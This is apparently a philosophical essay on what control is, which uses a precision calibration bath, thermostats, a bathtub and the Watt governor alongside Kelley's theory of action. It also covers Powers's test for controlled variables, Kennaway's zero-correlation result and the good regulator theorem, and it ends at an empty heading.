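A calibration bath, which laboratories use to test thermometers, can control temperature because it holds its fluid at a set value. Fluke's 7008 bath contains 42 litres of fluid, electric heaters, a refrigeration system and a stirrer. Fluke's 2025 data sheet, *7008/7037/7012/7011 Refrigerated Temperature Calibration Baths*, lists the 7008's stability as ±0.0007 °C when it is full of water at 25 °C.

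A very steep response to error helps make such precise control possible. The household thermostat in the worked example goes from no heat to full power over a band of 2.2 °C below the set point. Fluke's *7008 Users Guide* lists a band of 0.04 °C for water in the 7008 bath. If the band is too narrow, the temperature can swing back and forth. The stirrer has to mix the water well so that the controller can respond quickly.

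When the tolerance is this small, even a brief loss of control matters. Hart Scientific's *7008 Calibration Bath Users Guide*, an older manual from the Fluke division that made the bath, gives the bath's cooling capacity as 100 to 200 watts. If the cooling were already at its limit, another 100 watts of heat would warm 42 litres of water by 0.0007 °C in just over a second.

Hart Scientific also lists the conditions in which the bath operates safely: a room temperature of 5 °C to 50 °C, relative humidity of 15% to 50%, mains voltage within 10% of its nominal value, and minimal vibration. But safe operation doesn't guarantee precision. A bath could run safely in a storeroom at 45 °C without holding its water to within thousandths of a degree. For good results, Fluke recommends putting the bath on a level surface, away from draughts, extreme temperatures and temperature changes.

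Measurement specialists have separate terms for these kinds of condition. JCGM, the international committee responsible for their standard vocabulary, defines a rated operating condition as one that must hold for a measuring instrument to perform as designed. A limiting operating condition is an extreme that the instrument must withstand without damage and still work properly afterwards under rated conditions. A reference operating condition is one prescribed for evaluating the instrument's performance.

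These definitions are for measuring instruments, but they also fit the bath. Water at 25 °C is a reference condition, because Fluke states the bath's stability at that temperature. The advice about draughts is something like a rated condition, though it gives no exact limits. If the bath survives a freezing night in a van, we can't infer how steadily it would have held its water temperature there.

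### Exactness, frequency, variety and range

Calling the bath "precise" can conflate four properties: how closely it meets its target, how often it does so, how many targets it can reach, and how wide a range of conditions it works in.

Exact control can mean holding a temperature steady or matching the temperature that was set. Fluke gives the accuracy of the bath's temperature setting as only ±1 °C, more than a thousand times coarser than its stability. In an example from the user's guide, a bath set to 25 °C is really at 24.869 °C. It could hold that temperature all afternoon to within a thousandth of a degree. The user can correct the error by comparing the bath with a standard thermometer and adjusting two constants in the controller.

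A tolerance doesn't show how often the system meets it. The older Hart Scientific manual lists a "typical" stability of ±0.0005 °C, which leaves open how many baths fall short of that figure, or how often.

The 7008 accepts set points from −5 °C to 110 °C in steps of 0.002 °C, which makes more than 57,000 possible targets. The user has to change the fluid to reach all of them, because water would freeze at the lowest set points and boil at the highest. The bath is also steadier at some targets than at others. With water, Fluke lists a stability of ±0.0004 °C at 30 °C and ±0.001 °C at 60 °C.

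*Control*, a short summary of the philosopher Kearns's view, similarly distinguishes effectiveness (how reliably an agent produces an outcome), fineness, and extent (how many states of affairs the agent controls). Kearns measures the degree of control over an outcome by how probable the agent's attitudes make it. His example is a tightrope walker, who intends to cross the rope and therefore probably will. But the range of conditions needs its own entry, because the probability must depend on the conditions. Someone who will almost certainly cross in still air may be very unlikely to cross in a gale.

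Any of the four can change while the others stay the same. If a fault locked the bath's control panel at 25 °C, the bath could no longer be set to any other temperature, but it would hold 25 °C as precisely and as often as before, and in the same conditions.

### The bath and the thermostat compared

A constructed example, a water bath simpler and more fragile than the 7008, makes it easier to compare a precise system with a robust one. The bath's set point is 25 °C. When the room warms from 20 °C to 25 °C, the water warms by only 0.001 °C. Outside that range, either the heater or the cooler has reached its limit, and the water temperature changes by one degree for every degree the room temperature changes.

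A change of 10 °C outdoors moves the room by 1 °C, so the room thermostat reduces disturbances tenfold, while the bath reduces them 5,000-fold. Whether the thermostat tolerates a much wider range of conditions than the bath, as it seems to, depends on how much variation we allow in the outcome.

| Variation allowed in the outcome | Thermostat: width of outdoor range | Bath: width of room range |
|---|---|---|
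| 0.001 °C | 0.01 °C | 5 °C |
| 1 °C | 10 °C | about 6 °C |
| 2 °C | 20 °C | about 7 °C |

If the temperature has to stay within a thousandth of a degree, the thermostat works in a far narrower range of conditions than the bath, because almost any change in the weather would move the temperature by more than that. The bath seems to have the narrower range only when we judge each device by the tolerance that suits it, a degree or two for the thermostat and a thousandth of a degree for the bath.

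### Kelley's two basketball players

Kelley holds that control requires a success that is not an accident, and she distinguishes two ways a success can meet this condition. A success is circumstantially robust if the agent would still have achieved the same aim in slightly different circumstances. It is content sensitive if the agent would have achieved something slightly different had she aimed at that instead.

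Kelley illustrates this with two basketball players who both make a free throw. The first player's success is circumstantially robust because she could also have made the shot in colder air, when a bit more tired, or on an outdoor court. The second player's success is content sensitive because she can drop the ball cleanly through the hoop or bounce it in off the backboard or the front of the rim, though only in very precise circumstances. Kelley says that both players significantly control their free throws, in different ways.

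Kelley thinks that the flexibility of the player with the repertoire, in the circumstances the player is actually in, indicates significant control of another kind. So she thinks it would be misleading to say that the player doesn't have much control just because the player is not very robust. Her condition on control accepts robustness, flexibility or a mixture of the two, as long as there is enough overall.

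The distinction also applies to some older definitions of control. Dennett's requirement that A can put B into "whichever" state A wants is about content sensitivity, and Cziko's phrase "despite disturbances" is about circumstantial robustness. Kelley finds the same division among theories of action. She reads Donald Davidson's theory, which says an agent's beliefs and desires cause its actions, as requiring content sensitivity. She reads Harry Frankfurt's as requiring circumstantial robustness, because it says agents guide their movements and compensate for interference.

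In Ashby's game, a regulator that can cancel every disturbance can also produce any of the outcomes on request. A heater can have the second ability without the first. Suppose we add a power dial to the fixed heater and put it in the cellar, where the surroundings are always 2 °C. The room settles at 20 °C when the dial is set to 2,700 watts, and at 15 °C when it is set to 1,950 watts. Whoever turns the dial can choose either temperature, or many others. But if the surroundings warmed to 7 °C, every setting would make the room five degrees warmer than intended, and the heater would not correct the error.

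The constructed bath differs from both players. Unlike the heater with the dial, it corrects disturbances, but only over a narrow range. It can also have many set points. At least three views are therefore possible about how much control such a system has.

### Does a narrow range mean little control?

The argument for this is that a controller has less to do when its environment changes less. The laboratory's walls and air conditioning deal with frost, wind and sun before they can affect the bath. If two baths perform equally well in the laboratory but only one also works in a draughty corridor, that one clearly has more control.

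This comparison shows that a wider range of conditions adds to a system's control, not that a system with a narrow range has little control. The air conditioning may keep the laboratory's temperature within a five-degree band, but the bath, not the air conditioning, explains why the water stays within a thousandth of a degree.

A surgeon who needs an operating theatre is an even harder case for the view. She clearly has a great deal of control over where she cuts, even though she might be unable to complete an operation she performs every week without bright light, clean instruments and an anaesthetised patient. In the theatre, she adjusts to differences in patients' anatomy and to unexpected bleeding. The theatre keeps other conditions steady so that she can deal with these.

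The view is right about devices that succeed by luck. Suppose someone bumps into the switch of an old tank heater, and the new setting happens to keep the water at exactly 25 °C, but only when the room is at 21.3 °C. The heater has no thermometer and doesn't correct errors. It doesn't control the temperature, and its narrow range is a good clue to that. But the range alone can't be the reason it lacks control, because the bath and the surgeon also depend on special conditions.

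### Is it control of a different kind?

Kelley's view explains what is impressive about the surgeon. In the theatre, the surgeon can make a cut a few millimetres longer or shorter, or remove part of an organ instead of all of it. She could do none of this well in a field, but that doesn't make her any less able to choose in the theatre. The same goes for a bath with thousands of set points. Kelley leaves it unclear whether a heating system has aims of its own, so we can apply only Kelley's distinction between the two kinds of support to the bath.

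The lucky heater has neither kind. Its setting doesn't represent a target, and it can't correct for a change in the room. In this respect it falls short of even an unskilled darts player who happens to hit the bullseye. Kelley says the player's success is minimally content sensitive, because he would have hit the ground if he had aimed at it. But he would have missed the bullseye if he had aimed to hit it slightly later. She concludes that hitting the bullseye counts as his action only where the threshold for sufficient control is low.

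But variety of targets can't fully explain narrow control, because the bath with the locked panel can reach only one target and still controls the temperature of its water. When the room warms, it heats less or cools more, and the water stays at 25 °C. It has the same kind of control as the thermostat, but over a smaller range and much more precisely. Kelley's condition can accommodate this bath because she also accepts robustness. So her point about the versatile player shows that some narrow systems have a different kind of control, but not that all of them do.

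### Is it full control under stated conditions?

On the remaining view, it makes no sense to ask how much control the bath has without specifying the conditions. The thermostat also has limits, so it seems inconsistent to say that it controls its room but treat the bath's limits as a lack of control. Manufacturers already describe how instruments perform under stated conditions.

In a note in *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd supports part of this by saying that agents can possess control even if they succeed at high levels only in rare circumstances. He treats control as coming in degrees along several dimensions. One is the comprehensiveness of the reference set, which is how much of what could affect success the set covers. A high success rate under narrow conditions is therefore real control, and the narrowness should be reported too.

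The lucky heater is a problem for this view because it succeeds every time in a room at exactly 21.3 °C, so it seems to have full control relative to that condition. Anything that ever succeeds would then have full control relative to some description of the circumstances.

The view needs a restriction. Under the stated conditions, the system must have either a disturbance to correct or a different target to reach when someone chooses one. The bath passes because, if its heating and cooling stayed fixed while the room warmed by five degrees, the water would eventually warm by about five degrees too. The surgeon passes easily. The person with the power dial in the cellar has no disturbances to correct, but she passes because she can choose among many temperatures. The lucky heater fails because its one good condition contains no disturbance and it has no other target.

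With this restriction, I think narrow control is best understood as relative to stated conditions. It's still better to drop the word "full", because even within its range the bath has a tolerance and may occasionally exceed it. It's more informative to say that the constructed bath keeps its water within 0.001 °C while its room is between 20 °C and 25 °C. We can still call the range narrow, and give the number of set points separately.

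### Whoever keeps the conditions in range

Precision often depends on many people. For a laboratory balance, someone has to keep the room between 20 °C and 25 °C. Shimadzu compares a swinging laboratory door to a fan because it stirs the air and changes the pressure in the room, which disturbs the balance. The company recommends sliding doors and asks everyone to be careful, including people who never use the balance.

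Whether such people are part of what controls the outcome depends on what they are responding to. Someone who closes the door gently because she dislikes noise protects the bath from draughts, but she isn't controlling the temperature of the water. An air conditioner controls the temperature of the room, but it doesn't control the temperature of the water either, because it would do the same if the water were ten degrees too warm.

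A technician who adjusts the equipment to keep the water's temperature steady is part of what controls it, just as a person who works the LEGO balance by hand does the job of the computer program. The 7008, for example, has a valve that limits its cooling. If the cooling is excessive, Fluke tells the user to close the valve partway until a meter shows that heating and cooling are better balanced.

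The case is less clear for a technician who never looks at the water but keeps the room's temperature steady for the sake of the bath. She deals with disturbances before they reach the water, which is one of the ways of regulating that Ashby described, and relies on the bath to do the rest. Kelley allows that agents can control things through outside machines, as long as they use those machines as means to their goals. This technician does, so she shares in controlling the water's temperature, although she wouldn't notice if the bath broke down.

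Counting the technician as part of the system changes where the system ends and its environment begins. Suppose that she and the air conditioning keep the laboratory between 20 °C and 25 °C whenever it is between −10 °C and 35 °C outdoors. The technician, the air conditioning and the bath together then hold the water within 0.001 °C across a 45-degree range of outdoor temperatures. The bath alone can do so across only a five-degree range of room temperatures, so in an unheated shed it would lose that precision whenever the temperature left that range.

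The surgeon's colleagues differ in the same way. An anaesthetist who watches the patient and adjusts the drugs during the operation helps control how it turns out. The person who sterilised the instruments the night before controlled how clean they were, which the surgeon depends on, but can't respond to anything that happens during the operation.

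## Stable outcomes that a system does not control

The calibration bath controls the temperature of its water even though it does so only in a narrow range of conditions. A system can also reach the same outcome across a wide range of conditions without controlling it. For example, a ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back there after any push too weak to send it over the rim. The ball doesn't control where it ends up, even though its success rate across a thousand such pushes would be 100%.

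### The ball, the nail and the bathtub

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, first defines control much as Cziko does, but notes that this definition is too general because a nail can hold something in place against many forces. He therefore adds that a control system draws on a source of energy to keep the outcome where it is. This excludes the nail, and it seems to exclude the ball too, since the push that moves the ball up the side of the bowl also supplies the energy that brings it back down. A heating system, by contrast, uses gas or electricity to undo the effects of the weather.

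Kennaway also notes that under a constant push the ball comes to rest partway up the side, and that a harder push leaves it higher. The controller he compares it with cancels a steady disturbance completely. But complete cancellation can't be what distinguishes controllers from other systems, because the thermostat in the worked example lets the indoor temperature change by one degree for every ten-degree change outdoors.

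A bathtub with the tap running and the plug out is a harder case. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, uses it to show how a very simple system can regulate itself. Suppose for simplicity that the tap supplies 10 litres a minute and the drain lets out 1 litre a minute for each centimetre of depth. The water settles at 10 cm. If someone adds a bucketful, the deeper water presses harder on the drain and flows out faster until the depth is 10 cm again. If someone widens the drain so that it lets out twice as much at each depth, the outflow jumps to 20 litres a minute, then returns to 10 as the water falls to 5 cm.

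This is negative feedback, since a rise in the water level causes the level to fall. The room with the fixed heater works the same way, with the heater as the tap and the walls as the drain. If somebody opens a window for ten minutes on a freezing day, the room cools and then warms back up to 18 °C, although the heater's output never changes.

Most lavatory cisterns have a float that closes the inlet valve as the water rises, and a thermostat regulates heat in a similar way. Both have a part that responds to the outcome by changing the supply, whereas nothing in the bathtub adjusts the tap or the drain. That difference may be enough for an engineer, but someone who wants to know what control has to do with action may ask for more, because a float is as mechanical as a drain.

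### Wanting what happens anyway

Kelley holds that control requires an aim. On her account, a person who hits a steering wheel with her arm while waving to a friend influences the wheel but doesn't control it, because she isn't trying to do anything with it.

Aiming at a stable outcome is not enough to control it either, as Kelley's example of digestion shows. Your body would digest your lunch in many slightly different circumstances. Suppose you feel your stomach gurgling and form the aim of digesting your lunch. The food gets digested, as you aimed, and this is no accident. But you don't control the digestion, because your aim does nothing to explain it.

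Kelley's definition has a condition for each of these failures, along with the requirement that success not be an accident. She defines control over a "movement", by which she means a change in the mental or physical properties of some individual, and she defines it relative to a description of the movement. Somebody may control her arm's movement as "raising my arm" but not as "knocking over a cup". One individual controls another's movement under a description if and only if:

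1. Aim: while the movement is happening, the controller represents it, under that description, as something positive or to be realised. The representation has to belong to the controller, and not merely to a part of it or to someone else.
2. Modal support: the success isn't an accident, because enough slightly different circumstances or aims would also have led to a match between the aim and the movement.
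3. Explanation: the controller's aim helps explain why the movement has this support. The rest of the explanation must either consist largely of facts about the controller's own body and mind, or involve outside things that the controller uses as means.

The two individuals can be the same. Kelley's theory is that an action is a movement that the mover controls in this way.

The ball fails the first condition and the person with the gurgling stomach fails the third. But Kelley allows that digestion can sometimes be an action. If you eat your lunch in order to digest it, your aim explains why you eat it and therefore why you digest it. You then control your digestion in roughly the way that people control losing weight. You still don't control the particular contractions of your stomach, because your aim doesn't explain why those contractions occur rather than others.

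### The doctor's hammer

The second half of the explanatory condition comes from another of Kelley's examples. A patient intends to kick his leg. Unknown to him, his doctor can read minds and wants to fulfil the intention, so the doctor taps the patient's knee with a hammer and the leg goes up. The doctor is skilled enough that he would have made the leg go up despite many obstacles.

The doctor and the patient both aim at the kick, and both aims help explain it. Kelley thinks the doctor controls the kick and the patient doesn't. The explanation lies mostly outside the patient, who isn't using the doctor to move his leg and just happens to be there when the doctor makes it move.

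Kelley says that if the patient had known about the doctor's ability and had intended to kick by means of the hammer, both would have controlled the kick, though in different ways and to different degrees. Perhaps only the doctor would have controlled its force. On her account, a person uses something as a means only if they aim for it to be part of how they succeed, and this further aim helps explain their success.

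### The climber's nerves

In a case Kelley takes from Davidson, a climber intends to drop his partner, and the intention upsets him so much that his hands shake and he drops him. This is the best-known example of deviant causation inside the agent. Kelley's condition about outside means can't exclude it, since everything that explains the fall is in the climber's mind and body. Her definition therefore seems to imply that he controlled the drop.

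She has two replies. The one that concedes more is that any theory that relies on explanation faces the problem of deviant causes at some point. Her theory could require "the right sort" of facts about the agent's body and mind, and leave specifying those facts to later work.

Kelley prefers a less concessive reply, that the climber did control the drop to a small degree. He intended to drop his partner, so he succeeded by his own standard. He would also have become nervous and dropped his partner in a range of similar circumstances, and if he had intended to hold on, he would have held on. Kelley adds that he didn't control when the drop happened. She doesn't think he had the kind of control that intentional action requires, and if we set the threshold for sufficient control high enough, the drop isn't his action at all.

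This second reply is plausible mainly because the climber would succeed in so few circumstances. Suppose that whenever another climber intends to hurt someone, nervousness makes his hands shake uncontrollably before he can do anything deliberately, whether he is cold or warm, tired or rested. He would drop his partner in far more circumstances than the first climber would, so Kelley's second reply implies that he has considerably more control. Yet he seems no more in charge of what his hands do. Shepherd's requirement that a success come about by the agent's normal pathway doesn't exclude him either, since shaking is his normal pathway and it is reliable.

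The reliable climber has no say in the details. He can't wait until his partner is above a ledge, and if he changes his mind once the shaking starts, his partner falls anyway. His inability to stop the fall can't be decisive, because Kelley counts a frog's strike at a fly as an action even though it is more like pointing and shooting than like continuous guidance. But the frog can strike further to the left if the fly is there, while the climber can do only one thing with his nerves and can't choose when to do it. Kelley could say that he has some robustness and almost no content sensitivity, but on her theory he would still have a good deal of one kind of control. The more concessive reply looks safer, although it doesn't identify the right facts.

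### Whose aim does a thermostat serve?

The thermostat corrects errors, so it controls the temperature in the engineer's sense. Whether it also meets Kelley's definition depends on whether its set point is an aim and, if so, whose aim it is.

Kelley leaves open whether heating and air-conditioning systems represent outcomes as things to bring about or people only talk as if they did. Even if a system contains such a representation, she allows that it might belong to the sentient individual who built the system. She doesn't think that behaving as if directed towards a goal is enough to show representation, because a sunflower grows towards the sun without representing anything.

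The case for saying that the aim is the thermostat's own starts from what the set point does. Turning the dial changes which temperature the device corrects towards, so the dial's position stands for a temperature and also guides the heating. Weinberger thinks that some control devices have a better claim to a set point than others. A proportional controller, such as the thermostat in the worked example, settles at different values under different loads. Below its maximum, that thermostat's heat output in watts is:

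1,350 × (20 − T) = 1,350 × (18 − T) + 2,700.

The left side describes a device with a target of 20 °C that falls short of it, and the right side describes a device with a target of 18 °C that adds a constant 2,700 watts. Both describe the same device, and its behaviour fits them equally well. Only the "20" printed on the dial favours the first description. A controller that adds up its past errors is different, because its output stops changing only when the outcome equals one particular value. Weinberger says that such a controller has to keep track of its set point internally.

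This shows that a device can contain a definite target, but not that reaching the target is a success by the device's own standard. Kelley wants an aim to provide such a standard.

The owner is a more obvious candidate. She wants the room at 20 °C, turns the dial to get it, and relies on the thermostat to keep it there. Kelley's third condition allows this use of outside means, so she controls the room's temperature through the thermostat, as the informed patient would control his kick through the doctor. But Kelley requires the aim to exist while the outcome is coming about. Suppose an owner sets the dial to 12 °C to stop the pipes freezing, goes away for the winter and dies. The thermostat keeps protecting the pipes after she has ceased to have any aims.

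The designer might fill the gap. She wanted thermostats of this model to keep rooms at whatever temperature their users chose, and she set the dial's maximum temperature. But she may never have heard of this house, and she may be dead.

In *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, Winning (2019) holds that a controller in its own right must sort its inputs into distinct categories and select among distinct outputs, thereby setting its own standard for which response goes with which condition. An analogue thermostat doesn't do this, because its parts move continuously. Winning calls it a mere regulator and attributes the control to whoever designed, built or installed it. Without the distinction between controllers and regulators, he argues, we would have to say that the sun controls the planets, since its gravity keeps them in regular orbits.

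By his criterion, a cheap digital thermostat that rounds the temperature to the nearest degree and has three heat settings could be a controller in its own right, while a much more sensitive analogue one could not. It's hard to see why rounding should make the aim the device's own. We also don't need the criterion to exclude the sun as a controller, because if a passing star knocked a planet into a different orbit, the sun would not bring it back to the old one.

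In an occupied house, the relevant aim is best taken to be the owner's. The designer's aim explains why the device can serve so many owners. In the dead owner's house, the thermostat still controls the temperature in the engineer's sense, but perhaps nobody controls it on Kelley's definition.

In *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out*, Glanville (1982) questions whether even the engineer's description identifies the right part as the controller. The thermostat switches the heating, but the temperature of the room switches the thermostat, and the heating partly determines that temperature. Glanville concludes that the heating system at least partly controls the thermostat, and that which one we call the controller depends on our point of view.

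He is right that each acts on the other, but this does not mean that both are controlled outcomes. An observer can find out which of them the loop protects against disturbances.

### Powers's test

Powers devised his method of disturbing a variable suspected of being controlled for use with people and animals, whose set points nobody can observe directly. In *The Nature of Robots*, Powers (1979) describes an organism's behaviour as a consequence of its movements combined with unpredictable outside forces, not as the movements themselves. For example, a driver in a gusty crosswind constantly turns the wheel, but she stays in her lane from one minute to the next.

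Applied to the heated room on a day when it is 10 °C outdoors, the test runs as follows.

1. Guess which variable the system controls. Here the guess is the room's temperature, which is 19 °C.
2. Choose a small disturbance and work out what it would do if nothing opposed it. An extra heater of 300 watts would warm the room by 2 degrees, because the room loses 150 watts for each degree.
3. Apply the disturbance gently and measure the result. The room warms by only 0.2 degrees.
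4. Look for what opposed the change. The main heater has cut its output by 270 watts.
5. Check that the opposition depends on sensing the variable. If the observer seals the thermometer in an insulated box, the main heater stops responding to the room.
6. Repeat with other disturbances, to rule out variables that merely resemble the controlled one.

In the room next door, with the fixed heater, the same extra 300 watts produces the full 2 degrees.

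The extra heater supplied 300 watts to the first room but raised the total heat supply by only 30, because the main heater cut its output by 270. An observer who skipped the last step might conclude that the system controls the total heat supply. But when the weather cools from 10 °C to 0 °C, the total doubles from 1,350 watts to 2,700, while the room cools by one degree. Only the temperature stays nearly stable under both disturbances. The same comparison answers Glanville, because the weather changes the thermostat's state and the loop does not hold that state at any particular value.

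The disturbance also has to be one that the system can handle. At −10 °C outdoors, the main heater is already at full power and would stay there, so the extra 300 watts would warm the room by the full 2 degrees. The test would detect no control, although the thermostat does control the room on milder days.

The ball in the bowl shows why the second step needs care. It resists pushes strongly compared with a ball on a flat table, but the shape of the bowl and the weight of the ball already predict exactly how far each push will move it. With the thermostat, an observer can hold the heater's output fixed and see how much difference the heater's responses make. The bowl has no output to hold fixed, because its push on the ball depends only on where the ball is. Applying the test therefore requires knowing something about how the system works. The test also doesn't show whose aim the system serves.

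### Friedman's thermostat

Someone who only watches a system may misjudge what affects the outcome. The economics blogger Nick Rowe calls this problem "Milton Friedman's thermostat", after the economist, in a post that The American Prospect quoted. In his example, a driver keeps a constant speed on a hilly road, and the passenger knows nothing about cars. She sees the pedal and the road go up and down while the speed stays the same, so she could easily conclude that neither the pedal nor the hills affect it.

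In a house with very good heating, the fuel burned closely follows the outdoor temperature, while the indoor temperature hardly changes. The heating therefore seems to depend on the weather and to have no effect on the indoor temperature.

Kennaway simulated a controller of this sort. The controlled variable P is the sum of the controller's output O and a disturbance D. The controller changes its output at a rate proportional to the error, where R is the set point:

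P = O + D

rate of change of O = k × (R − P)

The output stops changing only when P equals R, so a steady disturbance leaves no lasting error. Kennaway set R to zero, let D vary smoothly at random for 1,000 simulated seconds, and obtained these correlations:

| Pair of variables | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | yes | 0.043 |
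| Disturbance and output | no | −0.999 |

He treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. The correlations are close to zero where one variable directly affects another, and almost perfect where two variables are connected only through a third.

The equations explain the first row. When R is zero, P equals the rate of change of O divided by −k. Kennaway proves that, over a long enough period, a smoothly varying quantity that stays within bounds is uncorrelated with its rate of change. Roughly, the quantity passes through any given level as often going up as going down. Neither more data nor small changes to the controller would make a correlation appear. Many methods for inferring causes from data assume that causes and effects are correlated unless there is a structural reason for them not to be. Kennaway concludes that these methods can't be used on control systems.

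The correlation between heater output and room temperature need not be zero. In the worked example, where the thermostat responds only to the current error, the heater gives 2,700 watts when the room is at 18 °C and nothing at 20 °C. Someone with an accurate thermometer would find a perfect negative correlation, as though heating made the room colder.

Changing the set point reveals some of the hidden connection. When Kennaway let the set point R vary as much as the disturbance D, the correlation between output and controlled variable rose to 0.718. Turning up the dial in the well-heated house would likewise show that the heating works. Kennaway also notes that when a disturbance should change the outcome but doesn't, the missing correlation itself suggests that something is counteracting the disturbance. Powers's test relies on this principle.

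### Stable but not constant

So far, control has meant keeping an outcome the same. Weinberger argues that many standard examples of feedback don't strictly do this. His main example is the Watt governor, which regulated the speed of steam engines. The engine turns a spindle with two balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve, and when it slows, the balls drop and the valve opens.

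When the engine's load increases, for instance when workers connect another loom, the engine settles at a slightly lower speed. The angle of the governor's arms depends on the speed and sets the valve, so the engine can't get more steam without slowing down. The speed is stable, in that it settles at one value for each load, but it isn't constant across loads. Textbooks often say that the governor keeps the speed constant when the load changes, but Weinberger points out that the equations in those same textbooks imply otherwise.

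Weinberger thinks it is more important that the governor matches the force from the steam to the load. The two must be equal in the long run, and the governor makes them equal through small changes in speed. He draws the causal relations twice, once for the short run and once for the settled system. In the short run, the speed and the valve affect each other. In the settled system, the load determines the steam supply, much as the flow from the tap determines the flow down the drain.

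This changes how one should intervene. If somebody held the engine's speed fixed by other means, the governor would stop matching steam to load. The same happens to the thermostat when its thermometer is sealed in a box at 19 °C. The reading is constant, so the heater gives 1,350 watts whatever the weather, and the room falls to 9 °C when it is freezing outside.

Even if Weinberger's argument is right, feedback may still control something. He accepts that the governor's speed depends only weakly on the load, and that it is accurate to say the governor keeps the speed within a limited range. A definition of control that says "at or near" a value, such as Cziko's, is therefore still tenable. Matching supply to demand can't replace constancy as the mark of a controller, because the bathtub also matches supply to demand.

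The argument matters most for living things. Organisms keep quantities such as body temperature and blood pressure within a range. Biologists call this homeostasis and often compare it to a thermostat. Weinberger notes that these quantities vary during the day, with sleep and exercise, and that some adjustments come before they are needed, as when insulin rises ahead of a meal. Some physiologists prefer the term allostasis, which emphasises adjustment to expected demands. A researcher who looked only for quantities that never change would therefore miss much of what a body controls. Body temperature, for example, falls during sleep. To find out whether the body has stopped controlling it or is keeping it near a lower value, the researcher would have to cool the sleeper slightly and see whether her body resists.

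## Whether control across many environments requires a model

The fixed heater succeeds only when its one setting happens to suit the weather, and nothing in it represents the weather. A system that succeeds in many different environments can't depend on one lucky setting, which might suggest that it must contain some knowledge of those environments. If so, success across a wide range of conditions would be evidence of a world model, an internal structure from which a system can work out the effects of its possible actions.

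### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument that control across many environments requires a model comes from Ashby's later work. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that designing a regulator requires building a model, which engineers had treated as one option among several.

In their setting, the system to be regulated is in one of a set of states S, and each state has a fixed probability. The regulator makes one of a set of responses R. The state and the response together determine the outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible, where

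H(Z) = −Σ p(z) × log p(z).

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it rises as outcomes spread more evenly over the possibilities. By the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always makes the same response to the same state of the system, so a mapping h from the system's states S to the regulator's responses R describes its behavior.

A constructed table shows how this works for a room whose heater has four settings.

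| Weather | Off | Low | High | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frost** | cold | cold | right | hot |
| **Mild** | cold | right | hot | hot |
| **Warm** | right | hot | hot | hot |

Suppose half the days are mild, a quarter are frosty and a quarter are warm. If the heater is always on low, the room is cold on frosty days, right on mild days and hot on warm days, so the entropy of the outcome is 1.5 bits. If a regulator sets the heater to high on frosty days, low on mild days and off on warm days, the room is right every day and the entropy is zero.

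The proof works by showing that a regulator gains nothing by mixing its responses to the same state. Suppose it tosses a coin to choose between high and low on frosty days. The room is then at the right temperature on seven days in eight and cold on the other, with an entropy of about 0.54 bits. Choosing high more often makes this split more uneven, which lowers the entropy. So an optimal regulator never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state. If it mixes responses that lead to the same outcome, it can drop all but one and do just as well. This leaves one response for each state, which is the mapping.

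The title claims that every good regulator must be a model, but the theorem covers only the simplest of the optimal ones. It doesn't cover the household thermostat, which isn't optimal because the room's temperature still varies a little with the weather. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models of what they regulate, though they call these unnecessarily complex.

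The word "model" causes more trouble, because it covers even trivial mappings. In the table, a heater left on full makes the room hot in all weather. The outcome's entropy is therefore zero, so by this measure the heater is as good as the regulator that keeps the room at the right temperature. A stricter measure of success would rule out the heater for a living room, but not for a timber-drying room, which is meant to be hot. There, the heater is a perfect regulator. It responds to every kind of weather with full power, which is still a mapping from weather to response, so it counts as a model of the weather even though the weather has no effect on it. Richens and Everitt (2024) make the same criticism in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, citing John Wentworth. They point out that the theorem shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state,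 and that this function could be trivial.

Conant and Ashby recognized that "model" is hard to define. They compared a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral with subway maps, found no natural boundary between models and other things, and remarked that adjusting the definitions could make almost any claim true, including their title. They still concluded that a brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment. That conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from their theorem, since even a stuck heater satisfies the theorem.

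The theorem also has little bearing on range, because it assumes one fixed set of probabilities for the states and holds even if there is only one state. Conant and Ashby add that if the probabilities change slowly, the best mapping changes with them. They don't say how a regulator could find the new mapping, which is the difficulty a system faces in an unfamiliar environment.

### The thermostat in a different house

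On the opposite view, the thermostat proves that control doesn't require a model. Its rule has no term for the walls, the wind or the sun. The designer had to know that heaters warm rooms and roughly how much power a house needs, but didn't have to put that knowledge into the device.

The thermostat depends little on such knowledge, as moving it to another house shows. Suppose the new house loses 300 watts per degree, twice as much as the house in the worked example. When it is 10 °C outdoors, the room settles at 18.2 °C instead of 19 °C.

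The heater with a thermometer on the outside wall does much worse, because its output of 150 watts per degree matches the heat loss of the first house. In the leakier house it still supplies 1,500 watts when the outdoor temperature is 10 °C, so the room settles at 15 °C. The figure of 150 is a minimal model of the walls, and the heater that contains it works in fewer houses than the other device.

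One reply is that the thermostat does have a model, because the state of its sensor varies with the temperature of the room. Anyone who knows how far the sensor's metal strip has bent can describe the room more briefly than someone who doesn't. The same is true of a thermometer, which controls nothing. The thermostat adds a rule for running the heater, and that rule doesn't stand for anything in the room.

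Another reply is that the rule itself is an implicit model, because giving more heat when the room is cold works only in a world where heaters warm rooms. But the same rule may be the best one for several combinations of walls, weather and fuel prices, and nothing in the device shows which combination it is supposed to represent. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, place the model in the thermostat's design and list the thermostat itself as having none. They hold that agency requires a representation of how actions relate to outcomes and an ability to adapt when that relation changes. If an installer replaced the heater with a cooling unit, the thermostat would run it hardest when the room was coldest, and nothing in the device would detect the mistake.

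Part of this dispute is about what "model" means. If anything that carries information is a model, a thermostat has one. But it has no world model, because a reading of 18 °C doesn't show what the temperature would be if the heater were off. It still keeps a room near its set temperature despite frost, guests, open windows and differences in the walls, so control across a wide range of conditions doesn't by itself require a world model. However, these disturbances all affect the same reading, and the same response corrects them. Other kinds of variation may demand more.

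### Richens and Everitt's theorem

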